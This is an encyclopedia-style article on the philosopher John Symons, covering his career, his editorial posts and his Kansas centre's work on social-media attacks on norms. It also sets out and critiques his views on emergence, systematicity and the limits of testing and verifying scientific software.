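# John Symons: career and philosophy of computing, emergence and AI

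## Education, posts and collaborators

John Symons is a professor of philosophy at the University of Kansas who writes mainly about how computers affect knowledge and social life. He came to the subject from logic and the science of vision, through a long interest in emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack and that are in some sense new relative to them. On his website, he lists the philosophy of technology as his current interest and formal epistemology, the philosophy of psychology and emergence as past ones. In most of his work on computing, he asks what entitles anyone to rely on results from software that nobody can check from end to end. He first asked this about scientists, and more recently about people who are scored by algorithms or who regularly talk to chatbots.

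The question belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what justifies belief. Symons and his co-authors rely heavily on epistemic opacity, a notion from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. A process is epistemically opaque to its user when the user does not know, or cannot know, the steps that affect whether its result is right. Not knowing the steps is different from being unable to know them. A student who presses the square-root key on a calculator probably does not know what happens inside, but could look up the method and work through it on paper.

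A hurricane forecasting program divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and gives each one starting values for wind, pressure, temperature and moisture. It then repeatedly applies approximate equations of fluid motion to every cell, moving the simulated time forward a little with each pass. The program does more arithmetic than a person could follow in a lifetime, and the forecaster sees a line on a map. If the line is wrong, the fault may lie in the physics, the starting data, the rounding of numbers or a coding error, and the forecaster can't tell which from the map. Such cases are common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), simulation entered science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, and some disciplines can no longer do without it.

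### Education and appointments

Symons earned a BA in philosophy and Asian studies at Connecticut College in 1994, then did his doctorate at Boston University. During his doctorate he held a junior fellowship in Vienna (1997–98) and a predoctoral fellowship at the Dibner Institute for the History of Science and Technology at MIT (1998–99). He finished in 2002 with a dissertation on computational theories of vision and the problem of explanation in neuroscience. His adviser was Jaakko Hintikka, the Finnish logician who did much to found epistemic logic, the formal study of reasoning about knowledge and belief.

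The University of Texas at El Paso hired him as an assistant professor that same year. He stayed for a decade and chaired the philosophy department from 2008. Symons dates his promotion to associate professor to 2006 in his 2022 CV, but to 2007 in one from about 2019. He moved to Kansas in 2012. *Symons from UTEP to Kansas*, a post on the philosophy profession blog Leiter Reports, announced that year that he had accepted a senior offer there.

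Kansas wanted an outsider to chair its philosophy department, which by Symons's account was going through serious disruption and turnover. He chaired it until 2017 and made six tenure-track hires in a department of fourteen. His CV quotes external reviewers who wrote in November 2019 that he "deserves tremendous credit for having righted that difficult ship." Symons chose that quotation himself, but the number of hires is easy to check. In 2021–22 he also served as interim chair of economics, an unusual post for a philosopher.

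Symons has been on the external faculty of the Lisbon University Institute since 2014, in a doctoral programme on complexity science. In October 2019 he gave five lectures at Peking University on physical computation and normativity.

Perkins (2025), in *I2S Director, CCSD Director Featured on Cybersecurity Podcast*, a University of Kansas notice of 14 April 2025, describes Symons as professor of philosophy and director of the university's Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics. Iowa State University's *A Conference for Students, Faculty, and Staff* lists him as a speaker for 12 March 2026, still in the Kansas philosophy department.

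### Journals

Symons became editor-in-chief of *Synthese*, a large journal of epistemology and the philosophy of science, in 2002, the year he finished his doctorate, and held the post until 2011. He also ran its companion book series, the Synthese Library, until 2013, and a Springer series called Logic, Epistemology and the Unity of Science from 2004 to 2012. He has run Texts in Philosophy, a series at College Publications, since 2005, and still listed it as current in 2022.

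Two later posts are closer to his work on computing. He became an executive editor of *Philosophy and Technology* in 2020, and Springer's *Editors* page lists him as associate editor for computation, cognition and philosophy. That page is undated and appears to be old, since it lists the editor-in-chief, Luciano Floridi, at Oxford. It is therefore uncertain whether Symons still holds the post in late 2026.

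The other journal is *Axiomathes*, whose editorial board Symons joined in 2012. He became editor-in-chief in 2022 and renamed it *Global Philosophy*. In an editorial, *The Ideal of Global Philosophy in an Age of Deglobalization*, he complained that local interests can capture universities and academic publishing and hamper their real mission, and said the new name was meant to signal a different model. He no longer edits the journal. Its page lists Ramón Alvarado, his former doctoral student, as editor-in-chief and Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, with whom Symons wrote a 2025 paper on artificial companions, as managing editor. Alvarado's own profile still listed him as editor-in-chief in late 2025.

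### The Center for Cyber-Social Dynamics

Symons has directed the Center since 2022. It studies how the internet and data-driven technologies affect society, politics and culture. Wichita State University's speaker profile, *Symons John*, says it also aims to help communities shape technology "mindfully and ethically". The Center is one of six research areas in the Institute for Information Sciences (I2S); the others include radar, photonics, computer systems and secure software. By 2018 Symons already held a second professorship in the university's Information and Telecommunications Technology Center.

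Its staff come from several departments. The Institute for Information Sciences' *Affiliates* directory lists two associate directors, the psychologist Omri Gillath and the historian Erik Scott. David Tamez, a philosopher of law and technology, was managing director as of February 2026, according to the institute's *News* page.

Much of the Center's public work is holding meetings. The Institute for Information Sciences' *I2S Hosts Two-Day Event Exploring the Future of Social Norms with AI* describes one that Symons and Tamez led on how AI may change social norms. It brought Kansas researchers together with visitors from the University of South Dakota and was meant to prepare a joint white paper. The Institute's *Events Calendar* lists others on fairness in machine learning, social cognition and agency, and the teaching of philosophy. In July 2025, Tamez posted from a conference on civility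 and politics, where one topic was whether accusing someone of lying is uncivil.

The Center's largest outside engagement was the 2026 conference of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP). IACAP's *CFP* named the Center as host for 15 to 17 July. IACAP (2025) invited papers for special tracks on the epistemology of machine learning, philosophers' use of large language models, and automation in science. The call for the automation track opened with "software-intensive science", the title of a 2014 paper by Symons and Jack Horner on research whose results depend on software too complex to check by hand.

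Symons is also lead investigator of a security project at the Center, sponsored by the US National Security Agency (NSA). SoS-VO's *Vulnerabilities in the Social Attack Surface*, on the website of the agency's Science of Security programme, describes the project's aims. He and his colleagues want to develop a theory of how hostile states use social media against norms and institutions, machine-learning models for studying such attacks, and defensive tactics. They also plan to study the history of Soviet and Russian information warfare.

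The phrase "attack surface" comes from computer security, where it means all the points at which an intruder might get in. Security researchers had already extended it to people, but mostly to people one at a time, as with an employee who falls for a phishing email. Symons (2024), in *Understanding the Social Attack Surface*, a set of slides for the project's kickoff meeting, thinks this misses the larger target. Institutions run on social norms, he argues, and legal rules alone will not keep most of them going once the norms have gone. He borrows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a norm. A rule is a social norm in some population when people prefer to follow it on two conditions:

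- they believe that enough other people follow it (the empirical expectation);
- they believe that other people think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (the normative expectation).

Brides in Western countries wear white because nearly all brides do and because they think others expect it of them. Neither reason depends on what the bride herself thinks of white dresses. In Symons's example of an official who takes bribes, everyone involved may privately think bribery is wrong and still pay because everyone else does. An attacker therefore only has to change what people believe about each other, not their moral views.

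On this account, an attacker can spread the idea that only suckers obey a norm, or can make a settled norm look contested. Even defending a norm can make it look contested, since a secure norm rarely needs defending. Symons's example is a notice asking people not to defecate in the philosophy department, which would make visitors wonder whether someone had. The attacker can also look for trendsetters, people with many connections and little to lose, such as those rich enough to walk away or popular enough not to fear being shunned. Some violations are always tolerable, so the attacker has to reach a critical mass. Defenders can try to spot such campaigns early, give trendsetters more of a stake in the institution, and avoid building apps that reward lying.

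The mechanism is plausible and Symons states it clearly, but the evidence that anyone was using it on purpose was thin in January 2024. He reported signs of coordinated Russian campaigns from an "initial analysis" of Twitter accounts with known Russian links, but gave no figures. Reformers also change norms by altering what people expect of each other, and one of the project's cases is the social media argument over defunding the police, in which many Americans took part sincerely. Bicchieri's two conditions explain how a norm gives way, but they don't distinguish an attack from a domestic dispute. An investigator also needs to know who is behind the messages and what they intend.

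Symons developed the part about institutions with Stacy Elmer, who was writing a Kansas dissertation under him on the ontology of institutions. The project grew out of earlier work for the same NSA programme on resilience, meaning roughly the ability of a system to keep working under stress. That earlier grant is the largest that Symons lists in his 2022 CV as principal investigator:

| Years | Funder | Subject | Amount | Role |
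|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | National Science Foundation | Food, energy and water systems in the Arkansas River basin | $2,500,000 | Senior personnel (Mary C. Hill led) |
| 2018–2023 | Department of Defense, for the NSA programme | Formal approaches to resilience | $580,000 | Principal investigator |
| 2010–2011 | Fundación Séneca, Murcia | Systematicity and the architecture of cognition | €35,000 | With Paco Calvo |
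| 2009–2010 | John Templeton Foundation | Computational theories of emergence | $67,000 | Individual award |

Symons put the Defense grant at $500,000 in his earlier CV. The $2.5 million went to a whole team, so it does not show how much he himself had to spend.

### Collaborators

Symons has written alone on emergence and the philosophy of mind, but most of his papers on computing have co-authors, who vary by subject.

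Symons's first collaborator was Hintikka. In 2003 they published a paper in *Philosophy of Science* that applied epistemic logic to how the visual system identifies objects, and Hintikka reprinted it in one of his own books in 2007. Symons also worked with Paco Calvo, a philosopher of cognitive science in Murcia, on systematicity, the pattern by which a mind that can think one thought can also think its structural variants. They edited the *Routledge Companion to the Philosophy of Psychology* in 2009 and a volume on systematicity for MIT Press in 2014.

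With Fabio Boschetti, who works on modelling complex systems, Symons turned towards computer models themselves. Their 2011 paper presents a minimal model of how interacting computational systems can generate novel properties, and their 2013 paper is about how such models can predict anything. In between, they wrote a chapter with two other authors, "What is a Model, Why People Don't Trust Them, and Why They Should". Symons has continued to write about trust in models, but his later papers are much more cautious about it than the chapter's title.

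Symons lists seven papers with Horner on software error, dated between 2014 and 2021. They cover topics including the limits of program testing, the code behind epidemic models and Google's claims for its quantum computer. The two have also been working on a book for years. Around 2019 its planned title was *Machine Learning and Inquiry*. By 2022 they had a manuscript called *Software and Certainty* under review, and Symons's site now lists that title as in preparation.

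Alvarado has the longest connection with Symons's departments. According to his CV, he took a BA at El Paso in 2011, while Symons was chair there, and a master's degree in 2014, then moved to Kansas, as Symons had. He defended his dissertation, *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, on 14 February 2020. Symons chaired the committee, which included Humphreys, who introduced the notion of epistemic opacity. Alvarado (2020) argues in the dissertation that a simulation is neither mathematics nor an experiment, and that scientists should hold it to the standards they apply to a telescope. He now teaches at the University of Oregon. He and Symons have written together on big data, trust in simulations and how data-driven systems can wrong people as knowers, and their textbook on the ethics of technology is forthcoming with Routledge.

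In his newest work, on chatbots and companionship, Symons collaborates with Gillath, a psychologist, and two younger philosophers, Sanwoolu and Syed AbuMusab.

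## Emergence, levels and the mind

Symons's early papers, about how people see and think, lead fairly directly to emergence. A single neuron can't recognise a face or understand a sentence, but a person can, so anyone who studies the mind has to explain how a whole can have abilities its parts lack.

### Two ways of identifying an object

In epistemic logic, a person knows something when it is true in every possible situation, or "world", that fits what the person knows. Knowing who someone is also requires picking out the same individual in each of those worlds. Hintikka thought that people do this in two ways. Niiniluoto, in a survey of the logic of perception, which Hintikka began developing in 1969, calls them physical and perspectival identification. Physical identification, which Hintikka also called public, relies on a thing's name, features and history, while perspectival identification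 relies on where the thing is from the observer's point of view.

Suppose Anna is at a party and sees a man by the window. In every possible world that fits what she sees, there is a man at that spot, so she can point to him or walk around him. But in some of those worlds he is the mayor, and in others the caterer. She knows from the newspapers who the mayor is, but not where he is in the room. Logicians write "Anna knows who b is" as ∃x K(b = x): there is some individual x such that Anna knows that b is x. If b is the man by the window, the formula is true when x ranges over individuals picked out by their place in Anna's view, and false when x ranges over publicly identified people. Once someone tells her that the man is the mayor, the formula is true on both readings.

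Neuroscientists had separately found two pathways in the visual brain. A "what" system, running towards the temporal lobe, recognises objects, and a "where" system, running towards the parietal lobe, locates them. Hintikka and Symons (2003), in *Systems of Visual Identification in Neuroscience*, match public identification to the "what" system and perspectival identification to the "where" system. They argue that the match is no coincidence and can help clarify neuroscientific theory at its most basic level.

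The distinction is useful because "identifying an object" covers two tasks that a person can succeed or fail at separately. But the logic may not explain the anatomy, because any animal that has to recognise food and reach for it needs both kinds of information, whatever logic its brain follows. The psychologists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner also argued in 1992 that the parietal pathway mainly guides action, often without awareness. One of their patients could post a card through a slot whose angle she could not report. Anna is aware of the man by the window and can talk about him, so if Goodale and Milner are right, the "where" system does not supply everything that perspectival identification needs.

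### Systematicity and representation

Hintikka and Symons describe what a perceiver knows and leave open what form the knowledge takes in the brain. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that it must take the form of something like sentences. Their target was connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units with adjustable connections. The argument runs roughly as follows:

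1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog.
2. This is a law about minds and not an accident, so a theory of how minds are built has to explain it.
3. Mental representations with reusable parts explain it. The same symbols for *dog*, *cat* and *chased* occur in both thoughts, and mental processes respond to how they are put together.
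4. Nothing else explains it, unless it is a way of building such a symbol system out of other materials.

They concluded that the mind is a symbol system, a view now called classical.

Symons denies the fourth premise. *Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis* (2001) challenges the inference from systematic behaviour to inner representations that work like the syntax of a computer program. The dynamical hypothesis is that cognition is better described as a system changing continuously over time than as the manipulation of symbols. Symons suggests that the structures of language are targets towards which individual brains develop. On this view, psychologists still need to talk about representations, but they don't have to find them inside the head.

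Symons's chapter with Calvo and Emma Martin, which he lists as *The Emergence of Systematicity in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (2014), addresses the same question in agents much simpler than language users. It bears on the same premise because, if systematic behaviour can emerge in an agent too simple to have anything like inner sentences, inner sentences are not the only possible explanation for it.

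Classicists usually reply that a network or dynamical system can be systematic, but that someone could just as easily build one that handles "the dog chased the cat" and fails on "the cat chased the dog". To explain the law of systematicity, they argue, a theory must explain why minds never turn out like that. If the explanation is that the system's states have reusable parts, then the system is a classical one implemented in an unusual way. Fodor and Pylyshyn also thought that animals without language are systematic, which is a difficulty for the 2001 proposal because a language cannot be the target for a brain that never learns one.

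The 2014 chapter's choice of simpler agents fits that last objection better, but it is hard to say whether the flexibility of an insect that can fly from the hive to a flower and back is the same thing as the ability to think a thought and its reverse. The reply seems strong against anyone who only presents an example of a systematic network. It is weaker against an account of why development or evolution would reliably produce one, which is the kind of account Symons needs.

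### Weak emergence and what computers can show

George Henry Lewes first used "emergence" in its philosophical sense in 1875, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. Accounts of emergence usually combine dependence with some independence. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, is interested in cases where higher-level things depend on physical parts at each moment yet seem partly autonomous in what they are and what they cause. Symons (2018), in *Brute Facts about Emergence*, requires an emergent property to be real as well as novel. A table's mass is not emergent, because it is just the sum of its parts' masses.

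Symons adopts the philosopher Mark Bedau's 1997 definition of weak emergence. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale rules and outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

The Game of Life shows the difference. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by the same rule. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step.

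In Conway's Game of Life, a horizontal row of three live cells becomes vertical after one step. The two end cells have one live neighbour each and die, the middle one survives, and the cells directly above and below it come alive. The next step makes the row horizontal again, so anyone can work out that it will be horizontal after a million steps without running them. Another pattern has a vertical row of three live cells, with one more to the right of the top cell and one to the left of the middle cell. It keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into small shapes that stay still, oscillate or travel away. People found that out by running it. Both patterns follow the same rule, but only the second outcome looks weakly emergent.

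Symons calls the incompressible run of steps a brute fact, meaning a fact with no further explanation, but it is a harmless kind because every step follows from the rule. He thinks real phenomena can be weakly emergent too, and gives the example of a particle carried along by a fluid. An astronomer can get Jupiter's position on a future date from a single calculation, but a computer has to work through the fluid's motion step by step to find the particle's position, because mathematicians have no general formula that solves the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

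But the lack of a known shortcut doesn't show that none exists. Symons himself insists on this distinction when he discusses consciousness, where the lack of an explanation doesn't show that there is none. It also applies to his fluid example, which he bases on the current state of mathematics. For the Game of Life, it has been proved that no method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. That proof doesn't show that any particular pattern lacks a shortcut.

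Weak emergence also adds nothing to the list of things that exist. As Symons points out, two patterns on a screen are the same sort of thing, even if only one has a shortcut. This helps to explain why Symons (2008) concludes, in *Computational Models of Emergent Properties*, that computer models don't shed light on general metaphysical questions about emergence, though they may plausibly explain particular cases. One model he discusses, by Christina Warrender, simulates the early stages of an infection. It treats the few cells involved as individuals and the far more numerous molecules as continuous quantities.

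A model like this can show that certain local rules are enough to produce a certain immune response. It takes experiments to find out whether real cells follow those rules, and checking that the code does what its author intended is a separate problem. The model can't show whether an immune system has powers beyond those of its parts. Everything in the simulation follows from the program and its inputs, so it can't demonstrate strong emergence, and leaving strong emergence out of a program is no evidence that it is absent from nature.

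In *A Computational Modeling Strategy for Levels*, Symons (2008) sets aside the assumption that an ideal microphysics is fundamental and starts from assumptions about inquiry. He argues that computational models built this way can preserve some common-sense intuitions about levels. This may well be a good way to clarify how scientists distinguish levels, but it doesn't settle whether higher levels have causal powers of their own.

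### Kim's objection to strong emergence

A strongly emergent property is new relative to whatever is fundamental in the world, and consciousness is the usual candidate. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, the best-known critic of strong emergence, singles out the claim that such properties bring new causal powers into the world, including powers over the things they arise from.

Kim uses the causal exclusion argument against strong emergence. Suppose Anna decides to wave and her arm goes up. If her decision is strongly emergent, it is distinct from the brain activity it depends on, and it makes a physical difference. Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical or fixed by the physical, also accept the causal closure of the physical world, meaning that any physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Some brain activity was therefore enough to raise Anna's arm. Her decision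 could only be a second, redundant cause, and it is hard to believe that every deliberate movement has two sufficient causes. Kim concludes that either the decision is not distinct from the brain activity, or it has no physical effect.

Kim also objected to reflexive downward causation, his term for a whole acting on its own parts. An organism is what it is because of its parts, so if it changes them, it seems to change the thing that is supposed to be acting. Kim thought this came close to absurdity.

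*Emergence and Reflexive Downward Causation* (Symons 2002) characterises emergent properties through the effects that structural relations have on the causal powers of the parts. The arrangement of the parts changes what they can do, so the whole need not act on them as a separate thing. *Physicalism, Scientific Respectability, and Strongly Emergent Properties* (Symons 2015) gives examples: a person in a crowd is more likely to be violent than the same person alone, and current theory describes quarks as existing only in combination with other quarks.

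This partly removes the circularity, but it doesn't answer the exclusion argument. Kim can reply that the arrangement of the parts is a physical fact, and so belongs to the sufficient physical cause. To establish that something new emerges, Symons would have to show that the laws of physics, applied to the parts and their arrangement together, don't determine what happens. The crowd example doesn't show that, and neither does the quark example, since the behaviour of quarks is part of physics.

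In *Kim on Emergence* (2002), Sydney Shoemaker gave a different reply to Kim. He held that the parts always have latent powers, which show up only in the right combinations. Symons objects that this builds every possible future into the smallest particles in advance. He compares the particles to Leibniz's monads, which never really interact and stay synchronized only because God coordinates them.

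### Could the laws themselves have emerged?

In 2015 Symons examined the premise that Kim's argument needs most, that physics is or could be complete. He compares a theory of the world to a book that lists every state the world can be in and which state follows each one. With four states there are 4⁴ = 256 possible books. In 24 of them each state has exactly one predecessor, so a reader who knows the present state can work out the whole past as well as the future. Physicists favour these books because the basic laws of physics don't lose information.

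In one book outside that group, d leads to c, c leads to a, a leads to b, and b leads back to a. A world that starts in d runs d, c, a, b, a, b and so on for ever. The states d and c are transients, meaning that they occur only once. A physicist living in the later part of this history would see only a and b alternating. She would write down two laws, find that they predict the future perfectly, and run them backwards to infer, wrongly, that a and b had always alternated. She could not discover the mistake from anything in her world. Symons argues that our own laws of physics might likewise have come out of an earlier process that followed different rules and left no trace.

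Symons's other argument, about the future, starts with two closed loops of states, each obeying conservation laws, in a book that doesn't mention any interaction between them. He adds a rule that links the loops and shows that the pair can settle into a new cycle in which the old rules no longer seem to hold. A physicalist who wants a complete book has to rule out such links in advance, which Symons considers ad hoc.

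The argument from transients is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than strong emergence. In the four-state world, the full book fixes everything that happens, including the a–b cycle. The physicist mistook part of the book for the whole. A physicalist can accept this and say that the fundamental laws are whatever the full book contains, even if nobody ever discovers them. Symons expects that reply and answers that the same doubt would arise about any revised list of laws. This shows a limit on our knowledge, since we can never be certain our list is complete, but it does not show that reality contains something no complete list would fix.

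Transients also differ from Kim's concern, which was with a whole and its parts at the same moment, because they involve laws that come from earlier laws. Even if the laws of physics emerged long ago, they might be closed now, and Anna's decision would still add nothing to the physical causes. The argument about unforeseen links is closer to Kim's concern, but a physicist who leaves out an interaction is making a claim that experiments can test, which hardly seems ad hoc. Symons therefore has a reason to doubt that anyone can prove closure, but no positive account of how an emergent cause could act if closure holds.

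### Brute facts and science

Even if strong emergence is possible, it may look unscientific, because accepting it means accepting that some things have no explanation. The British Emergentists of the 1920s were open about this. Samuel Alexander thought investigators should accept emergent qualities with "natural piety". His main examples, like those of his contemporary C. D. Broad, came from chemistry. But after Erwin Schrödinger published the central equation of quantum mechanics in 1926, most philosophers came to think that physics could explain chemistry.

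Symons thinks this verdict came too quickly. He cites philosophers of chemistry who point to ethanol and dimethyl ether, which have the same numbers of the same atoms but different structures and very different behaviour. Their basic quantum description is identical, so the structure has to come from somewhere else. Reductionists can answer that the two molecules are different stable arrangements allowed by the same equation. Symons claims only that whether chemistry is reducible is still an open question.

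His main defence concerns the principle of sufficient reason, according to which everything has an explanation. As a claim about reality, the principle faces a serious objection from Peter van Inwagen, who argued that it would make every truth necessary. Symons keeps it as a rule of method. If an airliner vanishes, investigators should assume there is a cause and look for it, because that policy has usually worked. They can do so without believing that every fact has an explanation.

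That seems right, and it is enough to make strong emergence compatible with scientific practice. But under the same rule, scientists should be suspicious of each particular brute fact proposed. Symons notes that proofs of inexplicability are rare. His example is Bell's theorem, which rules out explaining certain quantum correlations by local interactions alone. Nobody has such a proof for life or consciousness, and he says he has not made a positive case for emergentism. In *Emergence*, Kim (2006) had listed the lack of a positive characterisation of emergence as one of the concept's two main unsolved problems. Calling emergent properties brute does not solve that problem, because it means only that they lack an explanation.

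### Structural realism and materialism

Symons returned to closure in *Reconciling Ontic Structural Realism and Ontological Emergence* (2022), written with João Cordovil and Gil Santos. Ontic structural realists hold that the world is fundamentally made up of relations and structures, not objects with natures of their own. The three argue that this view is compatible with emergence, and that its defenders can deny emergence only by adding physicalist assumptions about closure that the view doesn't require. The argument fits Symons's 2002 reply to Kim, which also relied on structure, but it doesn't provide evidence that emergence occurs.

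Symons also edited *The History and Philosophy of Materialism* (2024) with Charles Wolfe of the University of Toulouse-Jean Jaurès. Its 31 chapters cover materialism from the ancient world to the present, including Indian, Chinese and Indigenous American traditions. Symons wrote about the physicalism of the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath and, with Wolfe and Eleonora Alfano, about whether materialism is atheistic. In the University of Kansas' *History and philosophy of materialism explored in new book*, he calls himself an emergentist, someone who believes that "genuinely new things appear over the course of natural history." He argues that nobody can do physics without mathematics, value judgments and consciousness, none of which materialism easily accounts for. A materialist could grant that physicists need all three and still hold that a conscious physicist is a physical thing.

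## Software error and trust in scientific computing

A simulation shows what follows from a set of rules only if the program applies those rules correctly. Symons has studied whether programs do so mainly with Jack Horner, who had already written about developing large scientific programs. In *Software Intensive Science* (2014), they argue that for any ordinary program of more than a few hundred lines, nobody has a practical way to find out how many errors it contains and under what conditions they appear. They say almost all modern scientific programs have more than 50,000 lines.

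### Counting the paths

Programs contain many conditional statements. A line might make the computer skip ahead if a mass is below 10 units and otherwise continue to the next line. The program can then run in two ways. A second two-way branch makes four, and a third makes eight. Symons and Horner call the number of possible routes the program's path complexity. If a program has M lines, with a two-way branch every N lines on average, they put its path complexity at 2 to the power M/N.

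They estimate that real software has about one branch in every ten lines, so a 1,000-line program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. At one test a second, they calculate, testing them all would take some ten trillion times the lifetime of the universe, which they put at 10 billion years. Faster testing helps surprisingly little:

| Lines | Branches | Paths | Time at one test a second | Time at a billion tests a second |
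|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 1.07 × 10⁹ | 34 years | 1 second |
| 600 | 60 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 37 billion years | 37 years |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years | 40 trillion years |

Every extra branch doubles the work of testing a program completely, so testing a billion times faster adds only about 300 lines to the longest program anyone could test in full.

Symons and Horner call a field software-intensive if it needs a program with at least 10⁸ paths, which they regard as the most that anyone could test in five to ten years. They equate this with about 300 lines of code. With one two-way branch every ten lines, a 300-line program has 2³⁰, or about 10⁹, paths. A program therefore reaches their threshold at roughly 270 lines, though the error doesn't affect their argument.

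The formula also holds only if the branches are independent. If two branches both test whether the temperature is below freezing, a run can take only two paths through them, not four. Loops increase the number of paths. The figure of 2¹⁰⁰ therefore only illustrates the scale, and the true count for a real program could be far lower or higher. Testing every path once would still not be enough to rule out errors. A program that divides 10 by whatever number the user enters has a single path, and it fails when the user enters zero.

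### Why a sample may not be enough

Scientists seldom check every case. To estimate a thermometer's error, for example, they apply statistics to a sample of readings, and a hundred or so is often enough. Symons and Horner argue that this method doesn't carry over to software. Ordinary statistical inference assumes that errors follow the distribution of a random variable, roughly a quantity whose values have definite probabilities, and nothing in a programming language guarantees that. A mistaken line may do harm on only one path through the program, which a sample can easily miss. Symons and Horner conclude that, without statistics, the only known way to characterise a program's errors is to test every path.

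This is the weakest step in the argument. Testers can supply the randomness themselves by drawing inputs at random from the conditions in which people will use the program. Each run then either fails or doesn't, and the failure rate is an ordinary probability, however many branches the program has. If 3,000 such runs all give the right answer, testers can be 95% confident that the program fails less than about once in a thousand runs.

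In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) discuss soak testing, in which engineers run a program for a long time and record its failures. They argue that the resulting statistics describe the program's observed behaviour, not the software itself. This distinction matters if one failure in a million could kill someone, or if people later use the program in new conditions. It matters less to a forecaster who wants to know how often a hurricane program goes wrong, because that is a question about the program's behaviour.

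A more serious limit on random testing in science is that somebody has to know the right answer. Weather forecasters learn it within days, but astrophysicists who simulate the centre of the Sun have only indirect evidence of what happens there.

There is also direct evidence of error. Symons and Horner cite a 1997 study by Les Hatton, who found that about 15 scientific programs, each of at least 50,000 lines, gave results with at most one significant digit. A reactor controller that imprecise might keep its coolant at 500°F, give or take 100 degrees, when the safe range is 500 to 525°F. They also describe a 30,000-line program that simulates bodies moving under gravity. It contains about 10,000 calculations that mix numbers stored at different precisions, and removing the mixtures changed its results. These problems are good reasons to worry about scientific software, and finding them did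 not require testing every path through the programs.

### Angius and Primiero

Philosophers of computing Nicola Angius and Giuseppe Primiero published comments on the 2014 paper. Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, agrees with that paper's main argument but denies that the problem is unique to software. Physicists can't test a law on every object it covers either, so the problem of untested paths resembles the problem of induction, which is how to justify a general law from a limited number of cases.

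Horner and Symons (2014), in *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, mostly address another of Angius's claims, that engineers already have effective methods for characterising software errors. One is static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it. Horner and Symons agree that programmers use it too little, but object that it can't take account of values that appear only when the program runs. This objection is too strong, since some analysers work out the whole range of values a variable could take, although they also produce false alarms. Another method is model checking, in which a tool searches a model of the program for violations of its requirements. Horner and Symons reply that the result applies to the model, which may differ from the program.

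The comparison with induction goes largely unanswered, though an answer is available. A physicist who has timed a pendulum at swings of 10 and 12 degrees has good reason to expect no surprise at 11. A programmer who has tested a program at inputs of 10 and 12 has less reason to expect it to work at 11, because one mistyped line can make it fail there and nowhere else. Generalizing from tested cases is therefore riskier with software, but the difference is one of degree, not the fundamental difference that Symons and Horner claimed.

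In *On the ontology of the computing process*, Primiero argues that the reliability of software is replacing the credibility of experts. His example is Watson, a quiz-winning program that IBM had adapted to help doctors diagnose patients. He warns that the more people trust a computational process, the less transparent its use becomes. He also suggests that laws of nature describe the world independently of anyone's experience, while code describes what a particular user can do with it. Horner and Symons resist the suggestion that software makes science less objective. They point out that the number of paths in a program is the same for every user, and that scientists who rely on software still aim at truth, though they are less able to live up to their ideals.

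### Verification has no general solution

Software verification means showing that a program meets its specification, a statement of what the program must do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Since a specification can require a program to halt, no algorithm can verify every program. Engineers might treat halting as a special case and ignore it, so Symons and Horner offer a proof that doesn't depend on it:

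1. A model of a specification, in the logician's sense, is any structure in which all its statements are true. A program satisfies a specification only if each model of the specification maps onto some model of the program in a way that preserves structure.
2. Nearly all scientific and business software has to do arithmetic, so its specification includes some basic axioms of arithmetic.
3. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic, those axioms have infinitely many structurally different models. Besides the ordinary numbers, there are systems that obey the axioms but contain extra, infinitely large "numbers".
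4. The program may contain mistakes, so the verifier must check each model separately, and each check takes at least some minimum time.
5. Infinitely many such checks would take for ever.

The fourth step doesn't follow. One proof can cover infinitely many cases, as when a student proves that the sum of two odd numbers is always even without trying every pair. Whatever follows from a set of axioms is true in all their models.

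A reviewer raised a different objection, that the strange number systems lie outside what people normally mean by arithmetic. Symons and Horner answer with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which supplies a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Adding the sentence gives one consistent system, and adding its denial gives another. They repeat this to get infinitely many models, which they say all contain only the ordinary numbers with their usual relations. But Gödel's sentence is true of the ordinary numbers, so a model in which it is false can't be the ordinary numbers.

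The proof therefore doesn't work as it stands, but its conclusion is true because it follows from Turing's result. In 1953 Henry Rice extended that result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

The conclusion also implies only that every verification method will fail on some program, so a method may still work on the program somebody needs. Suppose a program checks a hundred yes-or-no conditions and adds one to a total for each yes. It has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but we can prove without running any of them that the total never exceeds 100, because each condition adds at most one.

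Symons and Horner list systems that engineers have verified by model checking, including a control protocol for Philips stereos and hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states. In another of their examples, a system for protecting buildings against earthquakes, model checking found design errors, some of which would have made the buildings less resistant. These successes are hard to reconcile with their closing remark that verification is practical only for programs with fewer than about ten branches. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification. The proof assumed that the hardware behaved correctly and took years of work, so few scientific teams would have the resources to do the same for a climate model.

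### Big data

In *Can we trust Big Data?* (2016), Symons and Alvarado extend the worry to the software that companies and governments use to find patterns in data. They complain that critics of big data have concentrated on human bias, which affects every kind of inquiry, and neglected software error. Large systems often contain legacy code that still works although no current programmer understands how. Engineers work around it because starting again would cost too much.

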